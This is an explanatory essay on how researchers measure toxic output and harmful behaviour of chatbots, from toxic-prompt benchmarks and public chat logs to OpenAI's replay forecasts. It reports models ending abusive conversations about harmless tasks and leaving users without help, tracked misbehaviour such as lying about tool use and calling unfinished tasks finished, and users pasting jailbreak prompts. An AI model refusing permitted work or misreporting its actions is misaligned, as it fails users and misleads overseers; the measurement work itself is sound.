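For GPT-2, the published measure, A, was 88% on toxic prompts and 48% on non-toxic ones. The formula converts these to 8.1% and 2.6% per continuation. Toxic prompts look about three times as bad as non-toxic ones per continuation, but less than twice as bad on A, which compresses the difference because it cannot go above 100%.

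Prompts differ, however, in how often they produce toxic continuations, so the true averages must be higher than the formula's. Suppose that half of the non-toxic prompts never produce a toxic continuation and the other half produce one 12.1% of the time. In 25 tries, 96% of the second group will produce at least one, so A is again 48%. But the average chance is 6%, more than double the 2.6% from the formula.

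Raising the risk of an already risky prompt adds little to A, because a prompt that produces toxic output even half the time will almost certainly do so at least once in 25 tries. A is a concave function of h, so spreading the same average risk unevenly over the prompts lowers A. The average risk is therefore at least 1 − (1 − A)^(1/25), and equals it only if all prompts are equally risky.

The average also cannot exceed A itself, which it would equal if some prompts always failed and the rest never did. The published figures therefore allow these ranges:

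| Model | Toxic prompts: at least once in 25 | Possible average per continuation | Non-toxic prompts: at least once in 25 | Possible average per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90% | 8.8–90% | 60% | 3.6–60% |
| GPT-2 | 88% | 8.1–88% | 48% | 2.6–48% |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 7.8–87% | 50% | 2.7–50% |
| CTRL | 85% | 7.3–85% | 50% | 2.7–50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia setting | 82% | 6.6–82% | 44% | 2.3–44% |

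The ranges for toxic and non-toxic prompts overlap, so this measure alone does not prove that toxic prompts had the higher average. They almost certainly did, and later experiments that compared average toxicity support this. But a tester who wants a rate should publish the share of all continuations that were toxic, which takes no extra sampling. For GPT-2 without a prompt, the 33% converts to a single rate of 1.6% per text, because every text starts from the same empty input.

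### Larger models follow the prompt more closely

GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 in Gehman's experiment, yet their results were nearly the same. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI trained the two models on different data and a measure already near 90% has little room to rise.

DeepMind made a cleaner comparison in 2021 with Gopher, a family of models with up to 280 billion parameters. It used a tenth of Gehman's prompts, again with 25 continuations each, and grouped the results by how toxic the prompt was. Continuations became more toxic as the prompts did, and this increase was greater in larger models, up to about 7 billion parameters, where the effect of size levelled off. Without a prompt, toxicity was low at every size and slightly below that of the training data.

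Together, these two results are good evidence that larger models are better at imitating the text they are given, including its toxicity. If they had simply absorbed more abuse, their unprompted text should have become more toxic as well.

Google found that GLaM, a model with 1.2 trillion parameters that uses only some of them for each token, closely matched the toxicity of its prompts. On 10,000 of Gehman's prompts, its continuations became more toxic as the prompts did, while the human continuations became slightly less toxic. Google attributed the high toxicity of human continuations after mild prompts to the way Gehman had sampled the sentences. Google did not compare model sizes in this experiment, so GLaM is a second example of matching but not of the effect of scale. GLaM's continuations ran to 100 tokens, five times Gehman's limit, which gives toxic words more chances to appear.

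DeepMind then tried Gopher as a chatbot without retraining it. It placed a description of a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant before the conversation and turned Gehman's prompts into questions from a user. Toxicity no longer rose with model size, and among models with at least 117 million parameters it tended to fall slightly, except on the most toxic prompts. The larger models were apparently matching the description of the assistant as well as the user's words. DeepMind changed the form of the prompts and the instructions together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, but the model's parameters were unchanged and so can't explain the difference.

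### What instruction tuning changed

Developers now rarely rely on a description alone. They turn a plain "base" model into an assistant by training it further on requests and good replies, a step called instruction tuning. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two small open models, on prompts from a safety benchmark called DecodingTrust. They reported a "toxicity probability" for each:

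| Model | Toxic prompts, base | Toxic prompts, tuned | Non-toxic prompts, base | Non-toxic prompts, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99.50% | 79.26% | 21.67% | 4.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.75% | 62.79% | 20.33% | 2.58% |

It isn't clear what these percentages measure. They are probably the shares of prompts that drew at least one toxic output, as in Gehman's experiment, though the paper does not give the number of tries. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but the base Llama model's average on toxic prompts would then be 0.9875, which is impossible because its expected maximum score was 0.84. Comparing the percentages with GPT-3's 87% and 50% would not measure progress, because the prompts also differ and Jigsaw had retrained the classifier in between.

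The table's comparison of base and tuned versions is fairer. Tuning helped on both kinds of prompt, but the relative improvement was much larger on non-toxic ones. Llama's figure fell by 87% on non-toxic prompts and by 36% on toxic ones. For Llama, toxic prompts were about five times as likely as non-toxic ones to count as toxic cases before tuning, and about 24 times as likely afterwards. For Mistral, the ratio rose from just under five to 17. The gap in percentage points narrowed for both models, however, so a report could truthfully call tuned models either more or less sensitive to toxic input. Both models' figures for toxic prompts started so close to 100% that the measure may also hide part of the improvement.

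Part of the fall on non-toxic prompts probably occurs because tuning changes how the model treats a prompt. A base model continues half a sentence, while a tuned model is more likely to treat it as a message and reply, perhaps by asking what the user wants. This change is incomplete, and in one example from the study, the output finished the insult in the prompt, added a swear word and then declined to engage with that kind of language.

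Zhang and colleagues read a selection of the toxic outputs and classed every one as dependent on its prompt. This is weak evidence of imitation, because they picked outputs that were already toxic and had no civil versions of the same prompts for comparison. A sexually explicit prompt, for instance, may lead to an explicit continuation because of its topic, regardless of its tone.

### Quarrels and shared conversations

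Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, tested whether ChatGPT answers rudeness with rudeness, as people tend to. They transcribed five real arguments about parking from YouTube videos. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT 4.0 the argument so far and asked for "the most plausible response" by one named speaker to another. They scored its responses for insulting constructions, rude words, use of "you" and length, and compared them with what the speakers actually said.

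ChatGPT's lines were less impolite overall than the human ones, by about half a point on Tantucci and Culpeper's scale, where the word "idiot" alone scores three before any adjustment for length. It used more sarcasm and other indirect rudeness, which appeared in 27% of its turns and 9% of the human ones. Its impoliteness rose by about 0.08 points a turn as the arguments went on, and it eventually threatened to scratch someone's car. Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that sustained impoliteness can gradually override the model's safeguards, and they see this as a dilemma for any system that has to be both moral and human-like.

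The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because nobody insulted ChatGPT. It read a quarrel between strangers and predicted what one of them would say next. Tantucci and Culpeper insist that they did not ask it to reproduce human conversations, only to respond to each turn. But the most plausible reply to a furious driver is often a furious one, so a polite reply would usually have been a worse answer to their question.

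The rise over time has the same explanation. At every step ChatGPT received the real argument up to that point, and earlier work on the same recordings had found that the people themselves became more impolite from turn to turn. A good predictor's output would become more impolite too, without any weakening of safeguards. At one point ChatGPT even predicted a ruder reply than the real one. It had a newcomer telling another speaker to get a grip, when the woman had said "Excuse me" and politely asked someone to move.

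The study does show that ChatGPT would write threats and insults when a user asked for a plausible next line in a quarrel. A novelist would want that, but someone trying to obtain abusive messages might also find it useful. Such a prompt belongs with requests for abusive text, even though it never mentions abuse.

Real conversations don't require every user to play a part. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared through public links. They scored toxicity with Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool instead of the Perspective API. For each conversation, they averaged the scores of the user's messages and those of the model's replies, then correlated the two averages. The rank correlation was between 0.45 and 0.66 on every platform with both tools, and they concluded that more toxic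 users elicit more toxic replies.

A rank correlation uses only the order of the conversations' scores. By either tool, at most a few per cent of replies were toxic, so the rank correlation mostly reflects the order of conversations that nobody would call toxic, where a score of 0.002 outranks 0.001. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation gives more weight to high scores. For ChatGPT, with Detoxify, it was only 0.30, compared with a rank correlation of 0.66. With the moderation tool it was 0.53, and on Claude it was 0.80, though from only 946 conversations. There is clearly a link, but its strength depends a good deal on the tool and the statistic.

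Shared topics could produce such a link even if a user's rudeness doesn't make the model rude. A user might ask for a translation of an insulting message or the next chapter of an explicit story, and both the request and the reply would score high for toxicity. Requests for abusive text would have the same effect. In the older chats that Zeng and colleagues examined, these requests greatly outnumbered insults to the assistant among the messages that only the moderation tool had flagged.

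Averaging over a whole conversation also removes the order of events, so it cannot show whether a user started swearing only after a bad reply. Zeng and colleagues kept the order and found that, in 20 of 23 models, users were more likely to be hostile immediately after the assistant had apologised. The apology or the mistake behind it may have annoyed them. Either way, the model's behaviour can lead to hostility, and a correlation between averages cannot distinguish this from a user's hostility making the model's replies more toxic. People also choose which conversations to share, and they are presumably more likely to post one in which a chatbot swears back than one in which it stays calm.

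### Insulting a model that has a job to do

An experimenter has to keep the task the same and vary the abuse to find out whether abuse itself changes a reply. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to this design in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*. They asked eight recent models for help with harmless coding, factual, planning and writing tasks, in English and Chinese. Over five turns, the user went from a neutral request through frustration and insults to sustained abuse. Each model had 48 such conversations.

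By the fifth turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended 24 of the 48 conversations outright and GPT-5.6 Sol had ended 15, while four models had ended none. Claude Fable 5 always said it was still available, but its last reply contained work related to the task in only seven conversations, compared with 44 for Grok 4.5.

None of these results measures how often models give toxic replies. Guey and colleagues recorded whether a model withdrew, stayed available, worked on the task or objected to the user's tone, but they had no category for insulting the user back. Their results do show a problem that a toxicity score would miss. A reply such as "I will leave the conversation here" isn't rude, but it leaves a user who still needs working code without help.

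Guey and colleagues also ran a smaller set of conversations in which the user stayed frustrated for all five turns without insulting the model. On the two tasks that both sets shared, models ended 11 of 96 abusive conversations and 1 of 64 frustrated ones. The insults probably made models more likely to end the conversation than frustration alone did, but the two sets also differed in wording and in how much the user repeated himself, and they do not claim a causal effect.

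A direct test of retaliation would need little more than this design with an extra category. For each harmless task, the tester would write a civil and an abusive version of the request, sample many replies to both, and have graders who can read the whole conversation look for insults. The effect of abuse is then the average of h(abusive) − h(civil) over tasks. A third version, a civil request on a topic that involves offensive words, such as a question about the history of a slur, would show how much of a classifier's score comes from the topic. The parking arguments could serve as a further check if the tester asked ChatGPT what a speaker *should* say instead of what he would plausibly say.

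Even a large effect of this kind may matter little to an application that receives hardly any toxic input. If a is the share of inputs that are toxic, and toxic and non-toxic inputs produce toxic output at rates r_T and r_N, the share of toxic outputs that follow toxic input is:

a · r_T / (a · r_T + (1 − a) · r_N)

If one input in a hundred were toxic, and the Llama figures were rates per reply, which they probably are not, toxic input would account for about 5% of the base model's toxic replies and about 20% of the tuned model's. The tuned model's share is higher because tuning removed so many of the toxic replies to non-toxic input. Testing only with toxic prompts would miss most of the toxic replies from both models. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and finding the real share for an application requires a sample of what its users send.

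## Finding out what ordinary use contains

The company that runs a chatbot has the fullest record of what people send it, and almost nobody else can see that record. Outside testers must use conversations that people agreed to publish, posted themselves or donated, or use a model to simulate the user. All of these sources leave some people out, and privacy rules remove part of what the rest wrote.

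### Company logs

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model to estimate how often five OpenAI models misbehaved in real use. They removed identifying details and published only overall rates, so nobody outside OpenAI can read a conversation and dispute its grade. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The researchers could not release those logs, so they repeated the analysis on a public collection to let others check their work.

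A log covers one company's customers, and often not all of them. When OpenAI samples only from users who have allowed it, the sample omits everyone who refused, and those people may well have the most private things to discuss.

### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish what they wrote. Users had to agree twice but did not need an account. Between April 2023 and the end of April 2024, they collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, most often in the United States, Russia and China. Just over half of the messages were in English.

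OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of the user messages and Detoxify flagged 8.12%, using a low threshold of 0.1. Only 3.73% were flagged by both tools, and 10.46% by at least one. Zhao and colleagues read some of the messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, which suggests that 10.46% is the better estimate. Sexual content made up 89% of the messages OpenAI's tool flagged.

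They gave two reasons why their users may be unusual. The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for people who build AI models, and anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would not write under their own names. Users also knew that strangers would read their conversations, which may have kept some from pasting in private documents such as medical letters, though users still asked for pornography.

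In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published a million conversations from a free website where visitors could try 25 models. The conversations came from 210,479 internet addresses between April and August 2023. In one part of the site, Chatbot Arena, two models answered the same message and the user voted for the better reply. A moderation tool flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, about 5%. Zheng and colleagues expected the true number to be higher because the tool misses a lot of harmful content.

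The 5% for LMSYS is a share of conversations, while the 6.05% for WildChat is a share of user messages. A long conversation has more chances to contain a flagged message, so the two figures are not comparable. The tool flagged 3.65% of user messages in the English LMSYS conversations.

Zheng and colleagues themselves say that most visitors to the LMSYS site were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. Some groups of near-identical prompts probably came from scripts. Liu, Zhang and Choi (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025) consider WildChat closer to people's real needs, because its users brought everyday tasks while LMSYS users came to evaluate models.

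Privacy rules changed the text of both collections. The WildChat team removed names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and links. In LMSYS, placeholders replace many names. Suh and Chang found them in 28% of its English conversations in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026). These changes hardly matter for most harms, but they do matter for harassment of a particular person. A request for a humiliating message about a named colleague loses the name, and a model may respond differently to a placeholder than to a real name.

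A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025. Its late data contain huge spikes in activity that do not look like conversation, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* uses only what came before September 2024. The release also shows how unevenly people use a chatbot. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, counted 2.6 million users, nearly 95% of whom had a single conversation. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. A random 300 of those averaged 418 conversations each, which implies that about one user in 3,000 produced some 7% of the collection. A random sample of conversations is therefore far from a random sample of people. (Even the number of users is approximate, since it relies on internet addresses, which change.)

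### Shared, donated and simulated conversations

ShareChat, the collection of publicly shared conversations in which toxic messages and toxic replies tended to occur together, has no such observer problem, because people decided to share their conversations only after writing them. Yan and colleagues found the links through the Internet Archive, which stores old web pages. The moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages, with rates ranging from 1.3% on Perplexity to 4.0% on Grok. The collection leaves out conversations people kept private, presumably including many that a harm tester would most like to see. Yan and colleagues write of ShareChat and WildChat that "neither distribution constitutes a ground truth".

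Donated histories avoid some of this selection because they can include everything a donor asked, even long before hearing of a study. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and Karnam and colleagues paid 300 ChatGPT users to request their histories and donate them. The 138,000 conversations they received date from December 2022 to January 2026 and averaged six exchanges each, compared with 2.6 for the heavy users of WildChat. Health was the most common topic, at about 10%.

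The donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so light users are missing. Only four of the 300 were 65 or older. The researchers do not share the data and will delete it within three years of finishing the project, so other testers cannot run new models on the best sample for studying private topics.

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses a larger paid panel of 2,626 Americans, who sent more than 1.1 million prompts to ChatGPT and Gemini between July and October 2025. These people also volunteered, and people with secrets to protect are unlikely to sell their chat histories.

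A simulated user raises fewer privacy problems and can produce as many conversations as a tester's budget allows. Developers often train one on recorded chats, so it imitates the people in those chats. Suh and Chang trained separate simulated users on different collections of chats, gave them the same goals and had them talk to the same assistant. A classifier could still identify, with accuracy well above chance, which collection a simulated user had been trained on. The choice of collection also substantially changed assistants' scores and the gaps between them. A simulation leaves out anyone missing from the recorded chats, however many conversations it produces.

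### ToxicChat and the limits of the classifiers

All the toxicity rates above come from automatic classifiers. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how well these classifiers work on messages to a chatbot. They sampled opening messages to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an early open model, in March and April 2023. Four researchers labelled the messages, except those that the Perspective API scored as very unlikely to be toxic. In a trial, that shortcut missed one toxic message out of 48. Of the final 10,166 messages, 7.10% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreak attempts.

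The Perspective API, at a threshold of 0.7, found 2.7% of the toxic messages, and OpenAI's moderation tool found 11.7%. Most of the messages they flagged were toxic (91% and 84%, respectively), so their main fault was missing toxic messages. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, found 77% of the toxic messages, but only 6% of the messages it flagged were toxic.

Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to a difference in how people write. On social media, people mostly state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, and they can ask politely for something vile. To test this explanation, the researchers trained the same small language model on different sets of labelled text. When trained on Jigsaw's online comments, it detected 19% of the toxic chatbot messages. When trained on about 5,000 messages from ToxicChat itself, it detected 69%, and a larger share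 of its flags were correct. Detection of jailbreak attempts rose from 5% with the Jigsaw data to 84% with the ToxicChat data.

Such errors can badly distort an estimate of how much toxic input an application receives. If recall is the share of toxic messages that a tool finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct, then:

share flagged = true share × recall / precision

If 7.10% of messages were toxic and the error rates from the test held for all messages, the moderation tool would flag about 1.0% of messages and the Perspective API about 0.2%. A company that relied on the second figure would think toxic messages were 35 times rarer than they were. Both tools have changed since 2023, so these error rates are unsuitable for correcting a new count. A tester can measure the current rates by labelling a few hundred flagged messages and a larger random sample of unflagged ones.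 The unflagged sample matters more here because the tester needs it to estimate recall.

### How often users are hostile, and to which models

Zeng and colleagues ran their two detectors, the list of text patterns and OpenAI's moderation tool, on all 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS. The patterns covered eight kinds of hostility, from profanity to false claims of authority. In long messages, they counted most matches only if they appeared near the beginning or end, to avoid flagging pasted books and code. At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages.

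That figure is much too high as an estimate of how many messages mistreat the assistant, because many flags were wrong or concerned something else. The patterns for jailbreaks were right 82% of the time, but those for profanity were right only 12% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore set aside the moderation tool's flags for sexual and violent content, kept those for harassment and hate, and adjusted each group of flags for the share that a language model judged genuine:

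| Flagged by | Messages | Share judged genuine | Estimated genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Moderation tool only (harassment or hate) | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |

The total is about 13,470 of 1.5 million messages, or 0.90%. This estimate leaves out hostile messages that neither detector flagged. One researcher read 29 unflagged messages and found four that should have counted. The sample is tiny and came from one part of the data, but if even a small fraction of unflagged messages were hostile, they would outnumber those counted in the table.

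On the same website, the share of conversations in which the moderation tool flagged a user for harassment or hate varied 13-fold between models. Among 24 models with at least 2,000 conversations each, it ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model.

Most of the variation between models in how often users' messages are flagged reflects the people a model attracts and what they come to ask it, rather than the model provoking them. Zeng and colleagues separated each user's first message, which comes before the model has said anything, from later ones. The share of first messages that were flagged ranged from 0.20% to 7.03%, a 36-fold spread, while the share of later messages ranged only from 0.34% to 2.26%. Removing duplicate openings cut the spread for first messages to about 15-fold, which is still more than twice the spread for later ones.

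This argument is convincing for a single conversation, but a little less so for the model's influence in general. Someone who learned last week that a model will write anything may come back today with an abusive request already prepared. The model's past behaviour then helped cause that first message, even though its reply came afterwards. The data contain no user identifiers that would let anyone trace such returns.

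"Hostility" is also an imprecise word for what varies here. Most of the messages that only the moderation tool flagged were requests for toxic text, so most of the 13-fold spread probably comes from differences in how often people asked each model for such text.

Zheng and colleagues' own counts, which include sexual and violent content, show a similar contrast within one family of models. Users sent flagged messages in 3% of conversations with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna and 23% with the 33-billion-parameter version. A tester who used traffic from the smaller model to predict traffic to the larger one would have underestimated the share of flagged conversations by a factor of seven.

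A sample of opening messages, like ToxicChat, includes the prepared attacks but misses most of the frustration, which increases later in conversations. Jailbreaks and aggressive demands were most common in the first message, at 1.14%, and fell by half in the second. Profanity, insults and threats rose from 0.84% in the first message to 1.25% by the twelfth. The patterns for detecting insults and profanity were inaccurate, so the exact levels mean little, but the rise also appeared when the researchers followed only conversations that lasted at least twelve messages.

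### "Typical" has no single value

No figure for the toxic share of ordinary use applies to chatbots in general. The public collections differ widely even by the same tool:

| Collection | How conversations entered it | Conversations | User messages flagged by OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Free chatbot in exchange for consent | 1,039,785 | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Free site for trying and comparing models | 1,000,000 | 3.65% (English only) |
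| ShareChat | Links that users made public | 142,808 | 2.9% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users saved them with a browser extension | 94,145 | 0.16% |

The small difference between LMSYS and ShareChat may only reflect changes OpenAI has made to the tool over the years. Zhao and colleagues scored WildChat and ShareGPT for the same comparison, so the 38-fold difference between those two is real.

The collections differ in much more than toxicity. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to identify which of seven collections an English conversation came from, using only the user's words with the privacy marks removed. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. The seven included Arena-human-preference-140K, a newer set from the Chatbot Arena site, from 2025. The classifier could even tell the two WildChat releases apart 63% of the time.

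They then took pairs of collections and selected conversations from each so that both had the same mix of purposes, topics, lengths and kinds of follow-up question. Accuracy fell by only three to six percentage points and stayed between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% by chance. A tester who picks public conversations to match the topics of a homework tutor therefore may not have matched the way its pupils use it. Some of the remaining differences may have no effect on harm, but nobody can tell which without testing the model on both samples.

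The share of conversations flagged for harassment can have a large effect on a harm rate. Suppose a model replies harmfully in 20% of flagged conversations and in 0.1% of all others. Its overall rate would be 0.2% if it had Claude 1's share of flagged conversations, and 1.5% if it had FastChat-T5's. Both rates would be correct for typical usage of the same model by two different groups of people.

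### How far hostile benchmarks are from real queries

Kaur measured how much hostile test prompts differ from real queries by comparing two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people sent to the LMSYS site. She used two methods, both of which give higher scores to texts that are more alike. One counts the words in each prompt and gives more weight to rare ones, so prompts that share unusual words score as similar. The other uses a neural network to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.

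Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 when measured by word counts and 0.19 when measured by meaning. Their average similarity to the real queries was 0.057 and 0.055 respectively, less than a third as high by either method.

Some of that gap is to be expected, because texts on one subject will be more alike than a mixture of recipes, code and homework. A set of ordinary cooking questions might show a similar ratio. It would help to compare the real queries with one another. If their similarity is also about 0.05, the low similarity between benchmark and real queries may mostly reflect the variety of real use.

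Kaur also compared the sets as wholes, and by that measure AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries. This fits poorly with her description of the benchmarks as partly redundant samples of one narrow region, but it supports her more practical point that agreement between them would not show what happens in ordinary use.

She adds that the result does not show how far these benchmarks are from real attacks. A set of hostile prompts could be far from ordinary queries and still close to what attackers send, as its designers intended. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. She knows of none, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks.

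### Testers and provocateurs in the logs

The public logs do contain some real attacks, however, which raises an objection to separating ordinary use from hostile tests. If "ordinary" conversations include jailbreaks, scripts and people trying to embarrass a model, they may not be a different kind of evidence.

The logs mix ordinary requests with jailbreak attempts. Zhao and colleagues found that many WildChat users had copied jailbreak prompts from the internet word for word. One of these, an instruction to write explicit stories without restrictions, appeared 3,903 times from just 211 users. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both WildChat and LMSYS. In LMSYS, many of these prompts were jailbreak attempts in which the user was encouraging the model to go further.

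A person who pastes in a jailbreak to get an erotic story is both attacking the model's restrictions and using the service for something he wants, so no rule about tone can classify his prompt as only hostile or only ordinary. Benchmarks of hostile prompts still differ from random samples of use, because benchmark designers decide how many hostile prompts to include, while a random sample includes prompts like his about as often as users send them.

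Filtering a set of conversations can remove part of what ordinary use contains. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses WildChat but first drops conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify, along with those that the model refused at once. That is reasonable for a study of how models fail at everyday tasks, but a harm rate based on the remaining conversations would miss much of the harm.

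A tester should exclude conversations with people who are not the application's intended users. *EduWild* (2026), for example, collects 1,726 conversations with chatbots that teachers built for their courses. Of these, 900 came from the intended users, 741 from the people who had built the chatbots, and 85 from other teachers on the same training programme. The analysis of failures uses only the 900, because the rest reflect testing and exploration. If the builders and other teachers drew bad replies 5% of the time and intended users 1% of the time, the pooled rate would be 2.9%, nearly three times the rate for intended users.

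Anonymous logs seldom allow such a clean separation. On the LMSYS site, where people compare chatbots, those who came to test models were the intended users, so a harm rate that includes them is right for that site but a poor guide to a bank's help desk. A tester who has to borrow such data can calculate the harm rate separately for each kind of conversation, then weight those rates by how often each kind occurs in the application being tested. Even a rough count from a few hundred of the application's own conversations gives better weights than the LMSYS data.

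## Replaying real conversations to forecast harm before release

A company with logs of its own service can take recent conversations, have an unreleased model answer them and count the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They tested it at OpenAI by comparing its forecasts with how several models behaved after release. The forecasts were good at predicting which harms would become much more or less common, but overall they were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. One forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

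### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose GPT-5.4 is the candidate to replace GPT-5.2. The tester first samples users' messages uniformly at random from conversations with GPT-5.2. For each one, the tester keeps the conversation up to and including that message. For example, a user might have asked for a letter of complaint to a landlord, received a draft and then written "make it nastier". If the tester samples that second message, the replay keeps both of the user's messages and the draft, but not GPT-5.2's answer to the second message.

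GPT-5.4 then writes its own answer, in conditions as close to real service as the tester can make them. Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking. The tester adds any that matter to the list of known faults and finalises the grading instructions for each. The forecast for each fault is the share of replies that a grader marks for it. After release, the tester runs the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compares the results with the forecasts.

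With P again as the mix of inputs (here, conversations up to the point where the model replies) and h(x) as the chance of a harmful reply:

Real rate after release: Σ P_new(x) · h_new(x)

Replay: Σ P_old(x) · h_new(x)

Assuming no change: Σ P_old(x) · h_old(x)

A faithful replay accounts for the change of model but not for any change in what people send. Challenging prompts also test the new model, but they replace P, the mix of prompts people actually send, with a mix of cases that earlier models handled badly.

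Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning (the chain of thought) before they answer. Of the 20 categories tracked, eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine were mostly forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the user or developer intends, such as reporting an unfinished task as finished.

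The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use this second set.

This check cannot reveal harms that the graders miss, because the same graders score both the replay and the real conversations. If they miss half of all harassment in both, the forecast will still look accurate.

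### Turning a challenging-prompts score into a rate

To get a forecast from scores on challenging prompts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category. With x as the failure rate on the challenging prompts and q as the rate in production:

log q = α · log x + β

The researchers fitted α and β to three points, one each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's score to get its forecast. They added 0.5 to every failure count because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

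Three points are very few for fitting a line with two free parameters. For help with nonviolent wrongdoing, the published figures give a sensible slope of about 0.8. But GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts in that category, so the forecast from the line was 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 11.4.

For violent wrongdoing and sexual content, the slope is negative, so a model that did worse on the test would get a *lower* forecast. Of the three older models, GPT-5 failed the violent wrongdoing prompts least often (1.8%) but had the highest rate in production (35.2 per 100,000). This method forecasts rates poorly, though a developer with scores from twenty past releases might do better with it.

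### Which harms will rise and which will fall

To predict the direction of change, a tester only has to see whether the candidate scores better or worse than its predecessor. Williams and colleagues compared replay with challenging prompts in nine disallowed-content categories across three model changes, for 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

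Half of the challenging prompts' six errors came from one category. All four models had perfect scores on the extremism prompts, so each comparison was a tie, and a tie counted as wrong. The published results allow a recount without extremism:

| Comparisons | Replay correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
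| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| All changes, without extremism | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Counting the ties as errors is fair, since a test that every model passes can't detect a change. But the problem is in one set of prompts that has become too easy, and a developer could replace that set. The replay did better on the large changes, which matter most for a decision about release, but its lead is smaller and less certain than 92% against 54% suggests.

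### How close the rates came

The replay's forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates were more accurate than those from the challenging prompts in six of the nine categories. Across all three releases and all 20 categories, forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of 1.5-fold. But GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 cases per 100,000 replies, so even a forecaster who knew only which faults were common would get a high correlation.

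Assuming no change is a harder rival to beat, and it costs nothing. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome. If the forecast was p and a share q of real replies turned out to have the fault, the penalty per reply was:

L = −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest when p equals q, and errors on common faults generally add more to it than errors on rare ones. By this measure, the replay did better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. A test of whether the replay beat that assumption gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no evidence that it did.

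A few categories decided that result. Rates are cases per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Assuming no change | Replay forecast | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

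The replay correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which a forecast of no change from last month would have missed. On fabricated facts, the replay did worse than the no-change forecast by about as much. Excluding fabricated facts would make the replay more accurate overall, while excluding lying about tools would make it much less accurate than the no-change forecast. So results from these 20 categories don't show whether replays forecast rates better than last month's figures do.

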